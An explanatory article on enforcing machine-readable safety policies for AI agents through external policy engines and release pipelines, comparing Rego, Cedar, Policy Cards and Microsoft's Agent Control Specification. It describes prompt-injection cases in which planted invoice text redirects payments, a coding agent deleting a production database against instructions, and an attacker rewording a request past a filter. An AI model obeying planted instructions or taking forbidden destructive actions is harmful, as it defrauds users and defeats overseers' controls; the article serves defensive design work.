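# Policy-as-code for multi-agent AI systems: validating machine-readable safety rules in a release pipeline

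## Agents, policies and release pipelines: the basic parts

Policy-as-code means writing an organisation's rules as versioned files that software can check and enforce. The practice developed in network and cloud server administration, and developers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act on the world through other software. People write each safety rule, test it with automatic checks and deploy it through a release process, much as they would a program.

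The developers of an agent that pays a company's bills might write in its system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message) that it may pay only verified payees. If a fraudster then plants a line in an invoice asking for the money to go to a new account, whether the payment goes out depends on whether the model follows the system prompt or the planted line. Alternatively, the developers can put the same rule in a file, next to a list of verified payees, and have a separate program check the recipient of every payment against that list before the request reaches the bank. The program then blocks the payment even if the model follows the planted line.

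*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a similar case with a mid-sized open-weight model as the agent, using the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. Without a checking program, the attacks achieved their goal in 46.5% of 288 runs. When the program enforced three rules, including one that limited payments to recipients the user had named or who already appeared in the account's history, the figure fell to zero. The agent still issued a call carrying the attacker's account number or password in 122 of the 288 runs, but the program blocked every such call.

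Yu and colleagues wrote that banking policy themselves and already knew the benchmark, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Their second test is harder to discount because it used an airline's customer-service policy that came with a different benchmark. The model had this policy in its prompt, yet 66.3% of the calls that changed a booking or some other record broke a clause of it (36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation). With the rules enforced from outside the model, 2.6% did. A stronger model would probably break the rules in its prompt less often, but its developers would still be relying on its judgement at every call.

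In the second arrangement, the model still chooses which payments to propose, when, for how much, and what to do after a refusal. In 8 of the 288 banking runs, the agent responded to the planted text by sending money to someone already in the account's history, usually a dinner companion whose account number the attacker had wanted to learn. Nobody had asked for those payments, but the rule permitted them because the payee was known.

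In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for rules that exist only in a prompt. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. She objects to developers relying on the model to follow rules that a program could check exactly. She accepts prompts as guidance and acknowledges that some rules, such as one against flattering the user, have no deterministic test. Security practitioners Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, take the same view. In guidance reported by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they call for checking each individual action and refusing any that no rule permits. AWS has a commercial interest because it sells a service of this kind, but the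 argument does not depend on that interest.

Moving the rule into a file does not by itself ensure that the model follows it. *A2AS* (2025) describes policies that engineers keep under version control and that software inserts into the model's context window, the text the model works from. Reviewers gain a history of changes, but compliance still depends on the model. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use "policy-as-code" in the stronger sense that matters for safety, where an external engine evaluates each action against formal rules and decides whether to permit it.

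### Agents and the calls they make

A language model produces only text on its own. To make an agent, developers wrap it in a *harness*, software that gives the model instructions and carries out its requests. To act, the model emits a *tool call*, a structured request to an outside system that names a tool and gives its arguments. A payment might be a call to a tool named `send_money` with a recipient, an amount and a currency. The harness reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then generates its next step. The request always comes before the action, so a program can intervene between them.

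Developers connect multiple agents in a few common ways. An *orchestrator* splits a task and assigns the parts to workers. Baracaldo reproduces a prompt for an orchestrator called a "router", which sends each request to a research, writing or coding agent and assembles the answer. The prompt also includes an instruction never to share personal data, but that instruction alone does not bind the agents that do the work. *Peers* exchange messages with no agent in charge, as when one agent writes code and another reviews it. In *delegation*, an agent passes on a task together with some of its authority to act. For example, the payments agent might let a second agent buy currency on the company's account. Real systems mix these patterns. An orchestrator usually delegates, and its workers may exchange messages with each other.

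Checking is harder when agents are connected. Suppose one agent reads invoices, an orchestrator collects the results, and a third agent pays. The fraudster's account number now reaches the paying agent in an ordinary message from another agent. When the checking program inspects the call to the bank, the call is well-formed and comes from an authorised agent, and nothing in it shows that the number came from an outsider's document. Agents can also break a policy together while each obeys its own rules, for example by making several payments that each fall just below a limit.

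### One request, from proposal to log

Two components control whether an agent's proposed action goes ahead. The *enforcement point* is the place in the software that holds the action until a decision arrives and then applies that decision. The *policy engine* is the program that makes the decision by evaluating the proposed action and its context against the rules. (AWS uses "policy engine" to mean the collection of policies that its service evaluates.) Designers can put the enforcement point in the harness, in a gateway that all tool traffic crosses, or at a lower level of the system. *ActPlane* (2026) puts it in the operating system, where it can stop an agent from committing code unless the tests have first run and passed.

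Suppose the payments agent proposes to send 900 euros to an account number from an invoice. The enforcement point holds the call and sends the engine a request containing the tool's name, the arguments, the identity of the agent and its user, and anything else the rules need. The engine evaluates the request against its loaded rules and data, which include the list of verified payees. The account is not on the list, so the engine returns a denial. The enforcement point drops the call before it reaches the bank, and the agent gets an error message instead of a result. In the system of Yu and colleagues, the message names the rule and quotes the sentence of the written policy that the rule is based on, so the agent can try something else, such as asking the user. No language model takes part in the decision, which took about three microseconds on average in their measurements.

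The engine's decisions depend on where it gets its facts. If it accepted the agent's report that the account holder had approved the transfer, a fraudster would only need to persuade the agent to say so. Yu and colleagues therefore let the engine take facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages. They also tested attacks in which the planted text claimed that the holder had approved the change and that the payee was known. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 61 of 144 such runs, and the program blocked it each time.

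A policy engine can fail to give a clear answer in two ways, which need separate treatment. The first is that no rule matches the action, and then the *default decision* applies. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine, returns "undefined" when no rule yields a value. Undefined is not the same as false, so policy writers add a line that sets the answer to deny. Cedar, an open-source policy language created by AWS, has a built-in default. AWS explains that it refuses any request that no policy permits, and that one matching prohibition outweighs any number of permissions. The second is that the engine crashes or cannot get its data. An enforcement point that *fails closed* then blocks the action, while one that *fails open* allows it unchecked.

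The last part is the record. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, each logged event can hold an identifier for the decision, the revision of the rules in force, the input, the result and the time, and operators can remove passwords and other secrets first. An auditor can then establish, months later, which version of which policy blocked the 900-euro payment. The decision log does not show how the agent came to propose the payment, so the auditor also needs a *trace*, the ordered record of messages, tool calls, results and policy decisions in a run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor outside the agents that builds such a record while they work and links each action to the messages, results and exchanges between agents that influenced it. These links are the action's *provenance*, and they let a rule block an account number because of where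 it came from, even after two other agents have handled it.

### Where the method comes from

The separation of policy decisions from enforcement predates language models. In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* by Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin. Programs could already ask routers to reserve bandwidth, and routers granted or refused requests according to their remaining capacity. Network managers also wanted the decision to depend on who was asking, for what application, and at what time of day. The framework put a "policy enforcement point" in the router and a "policy decision point" usually on a separate server. The router sent the server a request and enforced the decision it received, and tool calls are now governed in the same way. The framework also required the router to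 consult the server even when a request carried no policy information, so that nobody could escape control by leaving the information out, and the same requirement applies to agents.

The "as code" in policy-as-code comes from server administration. From the 1990s, tools such as CFEngine let administrators describe the state they wanted a machine to be in, then put the machine in that state. As cloud computing increased the number of machines, teams began to keep these descriptions in version control, review each change, and deploy them automatically, which they called infrastructure as code. Rules about infrastructure could be managed the same way. Open Policy Agent's *What is Policy?* contrasts this approach with keeping rules in people's heads or on a wiki, which guarantees little, and with writing them into the code of each service, which makes them hard to understand and change.

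Policy engines were already common by then, but many served a single purpose, such as the access lists of a network device. Open Policy Agent accepts any structured data as input and has no built-in concept of what the data describes, so the same engine can check a server's open ports and a user's access to a salary record. Cedar policies permit or forbid actions. An agent's tool call is also structured data, so policy engines were easy to extend to agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks Cedar policies at a gateway between agents and their tools. In one example from the AWS documentation, a policy lets a refund agent process only refunds below $500.

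### The release pipeline

Software teams rarely put a change straight into service. It passes through a *release pipeline*, an automated sequence of builds, checks and approvals. A policy for agents can take the same route, in seven steps:

1. Write. The people responsible state the policy in ordinary language, for example that agents may pay only verified payees.
2. Translate. An engineer, or a language model whose output others then check, turns each sentence into rules that a policy engine can evaluate.
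3. Check. Programs examine the policy file without running any agent. These *static checks* can find a rule that names a tool the system does not have, or two rules that contradict each other.
4. Package. The build system joins the rules, their data and a version label into a *policy bundle*, which the engine loads as a unit.
5. Simulate. Engineers may *replay* the rules over recorded traces, where the agents cannot react to a denial. In a *closed-loop run* live agents act in a simulated environment, receive the denials, and can change course.
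6. Release. After approval, the bundle goes to the production system. Teams often start in *log-only mode*, in which the engine records its decisions on real traffic and nothing applies them; AWS recommends this as a way to test a policy before switching it on.
7. Monitor. Staff study the logs and traces for violations that got through and for *false blocks*, denials of actions that the intended policy permits. What they find sends them back to the first or second step.

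When the agents change, the policy must go through the release pipeline again, even if its rules haven't changed. For example, a team might give its payments agent a second payment tool that the existing rules don't cover. The policy's default decision would then apply, either blocking every call to the new tool or allowing every call.

All seven steps raise two questions, whether the rules express what their writers meant and whether the running system obeys them. The answer can easily be yes to one and no to the other. In one of the banking tasks of Yu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. The program refused the payment. Their written policy calls for the account holder to see such a number first, so the refusal is correct under that policy. The benchmark counts the task as a failure, and a company that bought the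 agent to pay its bills might agree. Inspecting the engine can't settle whether the refusal was right, because the engine did exactly what the file required. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based check on agents' tools, makes the general point that an engine can give the same answer to the same input every time and be wrong every time. It adds that the engine's rules are a specification that a machine can run, with no proof that the specification is complete.

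The payee rule may be exactly what the company meant and still not be enforced. A production server may have loaded last month's bundle, or somebody may have left the engine in log-only mode, where it records denials without blocking the payments. The agent may also have a route to the bank that avoids the enforcement point. *ActPlane* starts from this last problem. An agent that can run shell commands can start other programs, and a check that monitors only tool calls misses what those programs do.

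## What a machine-readable safety policy contains

A machine-readable safety policy describes actions and gives a decision for each, usually under stated conditions. Formats differ in what the conditions can refer to, what happens when rules conflict or none applies, and how much documentation is included with the rules. These differences are easier to compare using a single example rule, which forbids an agent that handles a company's correspondence from emailing outside recipients after it has read confidential data.

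To apply this rule, a program needs to determine whether the agent is trying to send an email, who would receive it, which addresses belong to the company, and whether the agent has already read anything confidential. The tool call contains the action and the recipients, and a data file can list the company's domains. Neither source shows what the agent has already read, and the formats differ most in how they handle this missing information.

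### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a document that accompanies one deployed agent and states what the agent may do. The document is written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Developers already publish model cards, which describe how they trained and tested a model. A Policy Card instead sets rules for an agent in a particular job and jurisdiction. Every valid card must match a schema, a formal template with ten required sections. The right-hand column below gives example entries for a hypothetical email agent.

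| Section | Contents | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, version, owner, dates | Version 1.2.0, security team |
| `scope` | Application, stakeholders, jurisdictions | Customer correspondence, United Kingdom |
| `applicable_policies` | Laws and internal policies behind the card | The company's data-handling policy |
| `controls` | Rules for actions, with any exceptions | The rule on outside email |
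| `obligations` | Steps that must follow under stated conditions | Tell the user why an email did not go out |
| `monitoring` | Events to log, detectors, retention and review periods | Log every recipient's domain, keep for 90 days |
| `kpis_thresholds` | Performance targets, and events that count as automatic failures | Any confidential file sent outside |
| `change_management` | Approvals for changes, and a plan for undoing them | Two sign-offs per version |
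| `assurance_mapping` | Codes for clauses in outside frameworks, such as the EU AI Act | The code for post-market monitoring |
| `references` | Links to related documents | The model card |

When the agent proposes an action, the `controls` section does most of the work. Each rule there has an identifier and five parts, and the email rule might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "AR-MAIL-DENY-OUTSIDE",
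  "subject": "agent",
  "action": "send_email",
  "resource": "email",
  "condition": "recipient_external == true AND confidential_read == true",
  "effect": "deny"
}
```

The effect can be `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`, so the company could send the email to a supervisor instead of refusing it. Cards also provide for exceptions, each with a named approver, a reason and an expiry. In Mavračić's card for a clinical triage assistant, a remote clinic can get a twelve-hour override, with a record of two people's approval and a callback reference.

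The condition is the weak point because the abridged schema printed in the paper requires only that it be a string. The schema would accept the line above, a misspelt version of it, or the words "use good judgement". It also doesn't define where the value of `confidential_read` comes from. The paper gives no default decision for an action that no rule matches, and no order of precedence for an `allow` rule and a `deny` rule that match the same email. Two teams could therefore build engines that make different decisions from the same card. Mavračić lists translation into Rego, Cedar and similar languages as future work. For now, a card is closer to a careful specification than to a program, though a validator does check its structure.

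It's also unclear what enforces the rules. Mavračić describes gateways that evaluate them, but also agents that read their own cards and check their own proposed actions. An agent that checks itself relies on the same model that a hostile email may already have misled. The paper includes worked cards for banking, medicine and defence, but no measurements of how agents behave under either arrangement.

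### Rego and Cedar

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, turns the condition into something an engine can evaluate:

```rego
package mail

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
    not deny
}

deny if {
    some recipient in input.args.to
    not endswith(recipient, "@example.com")
    input.session.confidential_read
}
```

A rule applies only if every line inside its braces holds. Here `deny` applies if at least one address is outside the company's domain and the session record shows a confidential read. Rego attaches no special meaning to the words `allow` and `deny`. In this file, `deny` overrides `allow` only because the writer put `not deny` inside the `allow` rule, and an action that matches no rule is refused only because of the `default` line.

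A Cedar request has a principal (whoever is acting), an action, a resource, and a context that holds any other facts. The same rule becomes:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when {
    context.confidential_read &&
    !(["example.com"].containsAll(context.recipient_domains))
};
```

Cedar builds `permit` and `forbid` into the language. It also builds in the rules AWS describes, which deny requests by default and let a `forbid` override any `permit`, so policy writers can't forget to add them.

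Both engines evaluate each request with no record of earlier ones, so they treat a call to `send_email` the same whether or not the agent opened a confidential file ten minutes before. The enforcement point therefore has to cover the agent's reads as well as its emails, record when a read returns confidential material, and include that information in every later request. It should get this information from the tool's actual result, not from the agent's report, as in the banking system of Yu and colleagues.

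If the enforcement point omits `confidential_read`, the `deny` rule in the Rego file is undefined, so `not deny` is true and the email goes out despite the default refusal. Cedar treats the missing field as an error and skips the `forbid` rule, so the `permit` rule still allows the email. The policy writer can avoid this by permitting outside email only when `confidential_read` is present and false, so that a missing field blocks the email.

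The engineers also have to decide how long "after" lasts, because the written rule doesn't specify it and neither language determines it. If the flag stays on for the whole session, an agent that opens one confidential file in the morning can't confirm a restaurant booking at noon. If the flag resets with each new task, the agent may carry the file's contents into the next task in its notes.

### The Agent Control Specification

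Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification on 2 June as an open-source standard for controlling agents while they run. It doesn't replace Rego or Cedar. Microsoft argues that those languages can be used to decide whether an action is authorised but don't represent an agent's working loop, so developers must choose for themselves when to call the policy engine, what facts to collect and how to apply the result. The specification standardises those choices. In its motivating example, which resembles the email rule, an agent's access to the messaging service Slack may be harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

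A configuration file called a manifest attaches policies to any of eight interception points. These are the agent's startup, the arrival of user input, the moments before and after each model call, the moments before and after each tool call, the final output, and shutdown. At each point the host, meaning the software that runs the agent and acts as the enforcement point, submits a snapshot of the current state. The specification's code turns this into a standard input for the policy engine, with these fields:

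- the name of the interception point;
- the policy target, which is the particular item under evaluation, such as a tool's arguments;
- the full snapshot, which may include earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of data the agent has handled;
- annotations, which are findings from classifiers, language models acting as judges, or outside services;
- details of the tool, including its security labels and its clearance.

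The email rule needs two of the eight points. When a tool returns a confidential file, the policy can attach a label to the result, which the host stores. Before a later call to `send_email`, the host puts the stored labels in the snapshot, and the policy compares them with the clearance that the manifest gives the email tool. Microsoft's email example is simpler. It denies every outside recipient, and its snapshot holds only the proposed call, so the decision doesn't depend on the agent's history.

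The announcement lists four verdicts. `allow` and `deny` have their usual meaning, `warn` lets the action proceed with a warning, and `escalate` refers it for approval. The policy could also redact content as a separate effect. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* documents the version inside the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which replaces those effects with a fifth verdict, `transform`. The policy returns an altered target, which the host uses in place of the original. A policy could, for example, strip the outside addresses from an email. Microsoft's page also requires the host to block an escalated action if no approval system is available. Both documents give the version as 0.3.1-beta, so a policy writer can't tell from the number alone which verdicts a host supports. Microsoft's page describes the June 2026 release as a public preview whose details could still change.

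Like Rego and Cedar, the specification stores no state between calls. This was a deliberate choice across the toolkit, and Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* says it makes the engine easier to scale and audit. Any copy of the engine can answer any request, and an auditor who has the snapshot and annotations can reproduce the decision. But the host must then store everything that needs to be remembered between calls. Although the specification fails closed, a snapshot with a missing label might not cause a failure, and the policy may evaluate it normally and allow the email to be sent.

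Under the specification, the same inputs give the same verdict, but the inputs include the annotations. If a language model labels which documents are confidential, it may label the same document differently on different days. The verdict may then change even though the policy engine applies each label consistently.

The toolkit has seven packages, covering matters such as agent identity and emergency shutdown as well as policy. Its policy package, Agent OS, accepts Rego and Cedar and also has simpler rules of its own in YAML, a text format common in configuration files. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, sets the default decision to allow. Each rule tests one field against one value, so no single rule can combine "outside recipient" with "confidential read". A writer can get the same effect with a chain of permissions:

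1. Allow any call that isn't an email.
2. Allow email to company addresses.
3. Allow email when the record states that the agent has read nothing confidential.
4. Change the default to deny.

The engine checks rules from the highest priority to the lowest and stops at the first match. The opening permission covers every other tool, so a restriction on payments or file deletion would need a higher priority to take effect.

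First-match evaluation also weakens a protection that the draft describes as a security invariant: a team can't override a denial set by the wider organisation. The protection works by rule name, so a team could add a higher-priority rule under a new name that permits all email, and the engine would reach it first. The draft includes a strategy under which any denial wins, but it isn't the default. The draft is also inconsistent about how to handle a broken Rego or Cedar engine. One section requires a denial when communication with the engine fails. Another has the evaluator skip an engine that returns an error and, if every engine returns one, apply the default action, which is to allow unless someone has changed it.

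### Rules over the whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, start from the agent's history instead of adding it to a request. They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path so far (the type, input and output of each completed step), s is the proposed next action, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, which rules about several agents need. The result is the probability that carrying out s would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce every score.

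In this notation, the email rule returns 1 if s sends an email to an outside address and P contains a step that returned confidential data, and 0 otherwise. Kaptein and colleagues give a graduated version in which every data source has a sensitivity level, and the score for an outside transmission is the highest level the agent has read so far divided by the maximum level. If the highest level an agent has read is 3 out of 4, any outside email scores 0.75 and any internal email scores 0.

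Ordinary access control is a special case that returns 0 for actions on the agent's approved list and 1 for all others, regardless of the path. It can block all outside email or none, but it can't base that decision on what the agent has read. A content filter can find an identity number in an email, but it can't tell that the agent wrote the email after opening a restricted file.

Rereading the entire path at every step would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues propose that the engine keep a few running values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has given approval. The running sensitivity value does the same job as `confidential_read` in the Rego file, but the policy engine maintains it instead of the host. Because these values only summarize the history, the exact wording of a rule matters. One of Kaptein and colleagues' policies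 blocks an outside action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. Read literally, this policy would let a supervisor's approval of one harmless email cover every later one. A stricter rule would tie the approval to a particular message.

An organisation will have many policies, and the engine combines their scores into one:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

Each term (1 − πⱼ) is the probability that the action doesn't violate policy j. Multiplying the terms gives the probability that it violates none, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the probability that it violates at least one. If πⱼ is 0.1 for each of five policies, v = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

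The multiplication is valid only if the violations are independent, an assumption that Kaptein and colleagues do not state. Real policies often overlap. If five departments have each written a rule about outside recipients, an email may well break all five or none, and the probability of a violation is then 0.1. If an email could break at most one of the five, the probability would be 0.5. The formula gives 0.41, so it overstates the risk for overlapping rules and will tend to produce false blocks.

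The engine compares v with thresholds the organisation has chosen, then allows the action, pauses it (for example, to ask for human approval), or blocks it and ends the task. If the blocking threshold were 0.4, these five policies would together stop an email that none of them would stop alone. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this as an open problem and recommend starting new policies in log-only mode.

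If policies return only 0 or 1, a single 1 makes v equal to 1, so one denial is enough to block an action, as in Cedar. But if every policy returns 0, v is 0 and the action passes. Actions are therefore allowed by default, unless the set includes an access-control policy that returns 1 for everything off the approved list.

The framework can also undercount risk across many agents. Under it, an organisation must keep the expected total of its tasks' final scores (the value of v at each task's last step) below a fixed budget. Suppose the engine allows an outside email with a score of 0.25, and the agent then finishes by saving a file. The graduated policy returns 0 for the save, so the task may add nothing to the total even though the email was sent. Adding up the risk of every step that went ahead, or keeping the highest score in each task, would avoid this.

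This is a conceptual proposal without experiments, by three people affiliated with Kyvvu, a company building such an engine. Kyvvu's engine currently treats its scores as measures of severity, because nobody has yet checked them against how often violations occur. The product formula has no clear meaning for severity scores. As Kaptein and colleagues note, most practical policies are yes-or-no rules, and these need neither calibration nor the independence assumption.

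### Policies in the prompt

The email rule is easier to express in a prompt than in any of these formats, because a developer can write it as one English sentence, without flags or labels. The model's context usually contains what it read earlier, and the model may recognise a salary spreadsheet as confidential even if nobody has marked it. It can also recognise that a lunch booking reveals nothing confidential. But if the model makes a mistake, nothing outside it blocks the email.

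The example policy in *A2AS*, written for an email assistant, forbids sending any email and processing messages marked "Confidential". In the sample exchange, a tool returns a week's emails, ten of them marked confidential, and the assistant says it left those ten out of its summary. The model has already received the ten emails by then, and its statement is the user's only evidence that it ignored them. The exchange is an illustration, not a test result. *A2AS* acknowledges that models may misread such policies or follow them only in part, and that small models may lack the reasoning ability to apply them reliably.

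The framework also includes "behavior certificates", which list the tools, files and commands an agent may use. Software outside the model enforces the list by checking the agent's operations against it. A certificate could keep the assistant from sending email at all, but its permissions are fixed, so a ban that applies only after the assistant has read confidential data would need an additional mechanism.

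Some systems use one name for both policies that depend on the model's cooperation and policies that do not. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes a "policy-as-code" layer for IBM's CUGA agent with five policy types. A Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the system prompt, and a Tool Guide adds advice to tool descriptions, so both rely on the model to follow them. An Intent Guard can stop a request before the agent sees it, Tool Approval pauses the agent until a person confirms a sensitive action, and an Output Formatter restructures the final answer.

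The layer improved results on two sets of business tasks. On 26 back-office tasks, an open-weight model's success rate rose from 49.2% to 82.3%. That rate measures correctly completed tasks, not prevented forbidden actions, and much of the improvement came from help with the work, such as warnings about unreliable data sources. In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, the Intent Guard, which matches requests by keywords or similarity of meaning, blocks an instruction to delete every contact in a customer database. They then suppose that an attacker gets past it by rewording the request and the agent writes code to delete a database. Tool Approval stops that code from running until a person agrees. Tool Approval looks for tool names in the agent's code and doesn't consider what the agent has read, so under the email rule it would have to ask someone about every email.

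## Turning a written policy into enforceable rules

A policy engine needs exact conditions, but written policies often don't specify them. The airline policy that Yu and colleagues tested requires an agent, before it changes a booking, to list the details and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". Suppose a customer asks to add a bag to one reservation and cancel another. The agent describes both changes, the customer says yes, and the agent adds the bag. The clause doesn't specify whether the agent may now cancel the other reservation or must ask again. A human employee would probably cancel it without asking. For an engine that records the confirmation, someone has to decide whether that record expires after one change or covers every change listed.

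With the policy only in its prompt, the airline agent's violation rate was 66.3% if each change needed its own confirmation and 36.8% if one confirmation covered the whole batch. The agent's behaviour was identical under both readings, so the choice of reading accounts for the gap. Under a retailer's policy with a similar clause, the rates were 30.8% and 13.6%.

The rules that Yu and colleagues enforced require the customer's approval for each change, and even a failed attempt uses up that approval. In one run, the customer approved a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the program blocked the agent's second attempt. The agent blamed a system restriction and passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the block, arguing that an agent retrying on its own can drift away from what the customer approved. Requiring new approval after a failed attempt is reasonable,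 but the sentence in the airline's policy doesn't state that requirement.

Either version of the rule would load without an error and give consistent decisions, so it is easy to lose meaning at this step without noticing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* states that its guarantees assume the policy faithfully represents what the user intended, and that they do not cover unsafe actions the policy permits.

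### A generator with two critics

Mondl and colleagues use language models both to write rules and to criticise them. Their pipeline works in a loop:

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and generates a Cedar schema, which lists the available actions and the type of every field.
2. A language model receives the schema, the agent's system prompt, the tool definitions and the policy documents, and writes a set of Cedar rules.
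3. A deterministic critic, built on Cedar's own tools, checks the syntax, compares the rules with the schema, and looks for rules that are vacuous or conflict. It returns any errors to the generator, which gets up to three retries.
4. A model critic, consisting of two calls to a smaller language model, compares the rules with the original text under a scoring rubric and returns its objections.

The loop ends when the rules pass both critics. The deterministic critic can detect a rule that refers to a nonexistent action, but it can't determine whether one approval covers two changes. Only the model critic checks meaning, and it uses the same ambiguous sentence as the generator.

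Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so they used an 88-rule policy that Hong and colleagues had written for it in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (2026), and hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. They replayed recorded agent traces through the Cedar rules. Depending on the condition, the agents had used raw web requests, typed tools with defined arguments, or typed tools with the hand-coded checks added. The adversarial tasks contain prompts designed to make the agent break the policy.

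| Tasks | Agent's tools | Blocked, all traces | Blocked, traces with an attempted write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools and hand-coded checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools and hand-coded checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

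Mondl and colleagues present these rates as evidence of coverage. Even where the hand-coded checks had already eliminated every violation within their scope, the Cedar rules blocked more than half of the ordinary traces. They attribute these blocks to the rest of the policy. But the ordinary tasks are legitimate work, such as recording an observation or ordering a medication. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary traces in which an agent tried to write anything (253 of 259 in all), and a single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100% in every row.

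The paper states that it evaluates coverage, not usefulness. A replay couldn't have measured usefulness because the recorded agents couldn't react to a denial. Two confirmation rules each denied 416 calls, more than any other rule. Both require the agent to have restated the patient's identity and the user to have confirmed in the latest message. An agent that would have asked the doctor to confirm, received a yes and completed the order counts as blocked, just like one that would have given up.

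The coverage claim is also hard to check. Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the 88 rules their Cedar set covers. Comments in the published files link the Cedar rules to 17 numbered clauses in four of the policy's eight sections. On ordinary tasks with raw web requests, Hong and colleagues' 23 rules found violations in 39.0% of traces, while the Cedar rules blocked 30.3%. If both figures describe the same traces, the automatic rules missed some violations that the manual rules caught.

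Mondl and colleagues say that traces without a write cannot be blocked, but with typed tools their rules blocked 173 ordinary traces, only 79 of which contained a write. Some rules denied calls for reasons unrelated to writes. One forbids any tool call after a tool error and denied 346 calls, and another limits searches to 50 records and denied 139. The policy asks the agent to retrieve only what it needs, and the limit of 50 was added when the policy was translated into rules.

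Other clauses changed more. The policy requires confirmation of the exact intended content of a write, but the rule checks only that the agent restated the patient's identity and that the user confirmed. Under the policy, the agent must ask whether the user wants a duplicate entry, but the rule forbids duplicates because the recorded traces don't contain the user's answer. A clause about confirming batches of changes has no rule, because applying it would require judging whether the agent had summarised the planned changes. The published rules don't clear the confirmation flag after a write, so one confirmation appears to cover every write until the user's next message. Yu and colleagues interpreted a very similar clause the opposite way.

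Cedar's analysis doesn't cover the code that supplies the facts used by the rules. One rule requires an allergy check before a prescription. It reads a flag that separate code sets when an earlier user message matches a pattern of words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none". Whether the rule enforces the clause depends mostly on that pattern, which neither critic examines.

To allow a fair comparison with the hand-coded checks, Mondl and colleagues also had a language model transcribe constraints from the software behind Hong and colleagues' tools. One transcribed rule requires any priority on a service request to be "stat", meaning immediate. A rule from the policy forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. Together, the two rules block a routine referral whether the agent marks it "routine" or "stat", so it passes only if it has no priority. A check for contradictions may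 miss this problem because some requests satisfy both rules. The transcribed rule denied 280 calls.

### Rules that cannot work

Yu and colleagues treat everything a language model extracts from a policy as untrusted input. Their compiler, NOMOS, has four passes, and only one of them uses a language model:

1. *Parse.* A program splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
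2. *Extract.* A language model proposes rules that block certain tools under a certain condition. It must pick the condition from a fixed list, which a person has written in advance along with code to evaluate each entry. The compiler repeats this pass five times.
3. *Resolve.* A program compares each proposed rule with the tool definitions, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. Rules that appear in only a minority of the five extractions drop out.
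4. *Materialise.* The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

In an earlier version, the model wrote conditions freely and sometimes inverted a rule, so that the rule blocked the permitted case. The fixed list was added in response, and the compiler now derives each rule's type from the chosen condition. A *precondition* blocks a call until some fact holds, and a *prohibition* blocks a call while some fact holds. If the fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through, as the `forbid` rule on outside email did when `confidential_read` was absent. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

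The third pass found structural defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (36.7%) and 7 of 53 proposed retail rules (13.2%). All of them named real tools.

| Defect | Airline | Retail | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Repair |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read | 5 | 0 | Repair |
| The condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 | Remove the rule from that tool |
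| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Reject |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Reject |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by looking up their user ID. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools used for authentication. Under that rule, the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool. The repaired rule exempts the two lookup tools. Mondl and colleagues' rule about tool errors may have a similar flaw. It forbids every call while the last tool result is an error, so if only a successful call can clear that state, one error would block all later calls.

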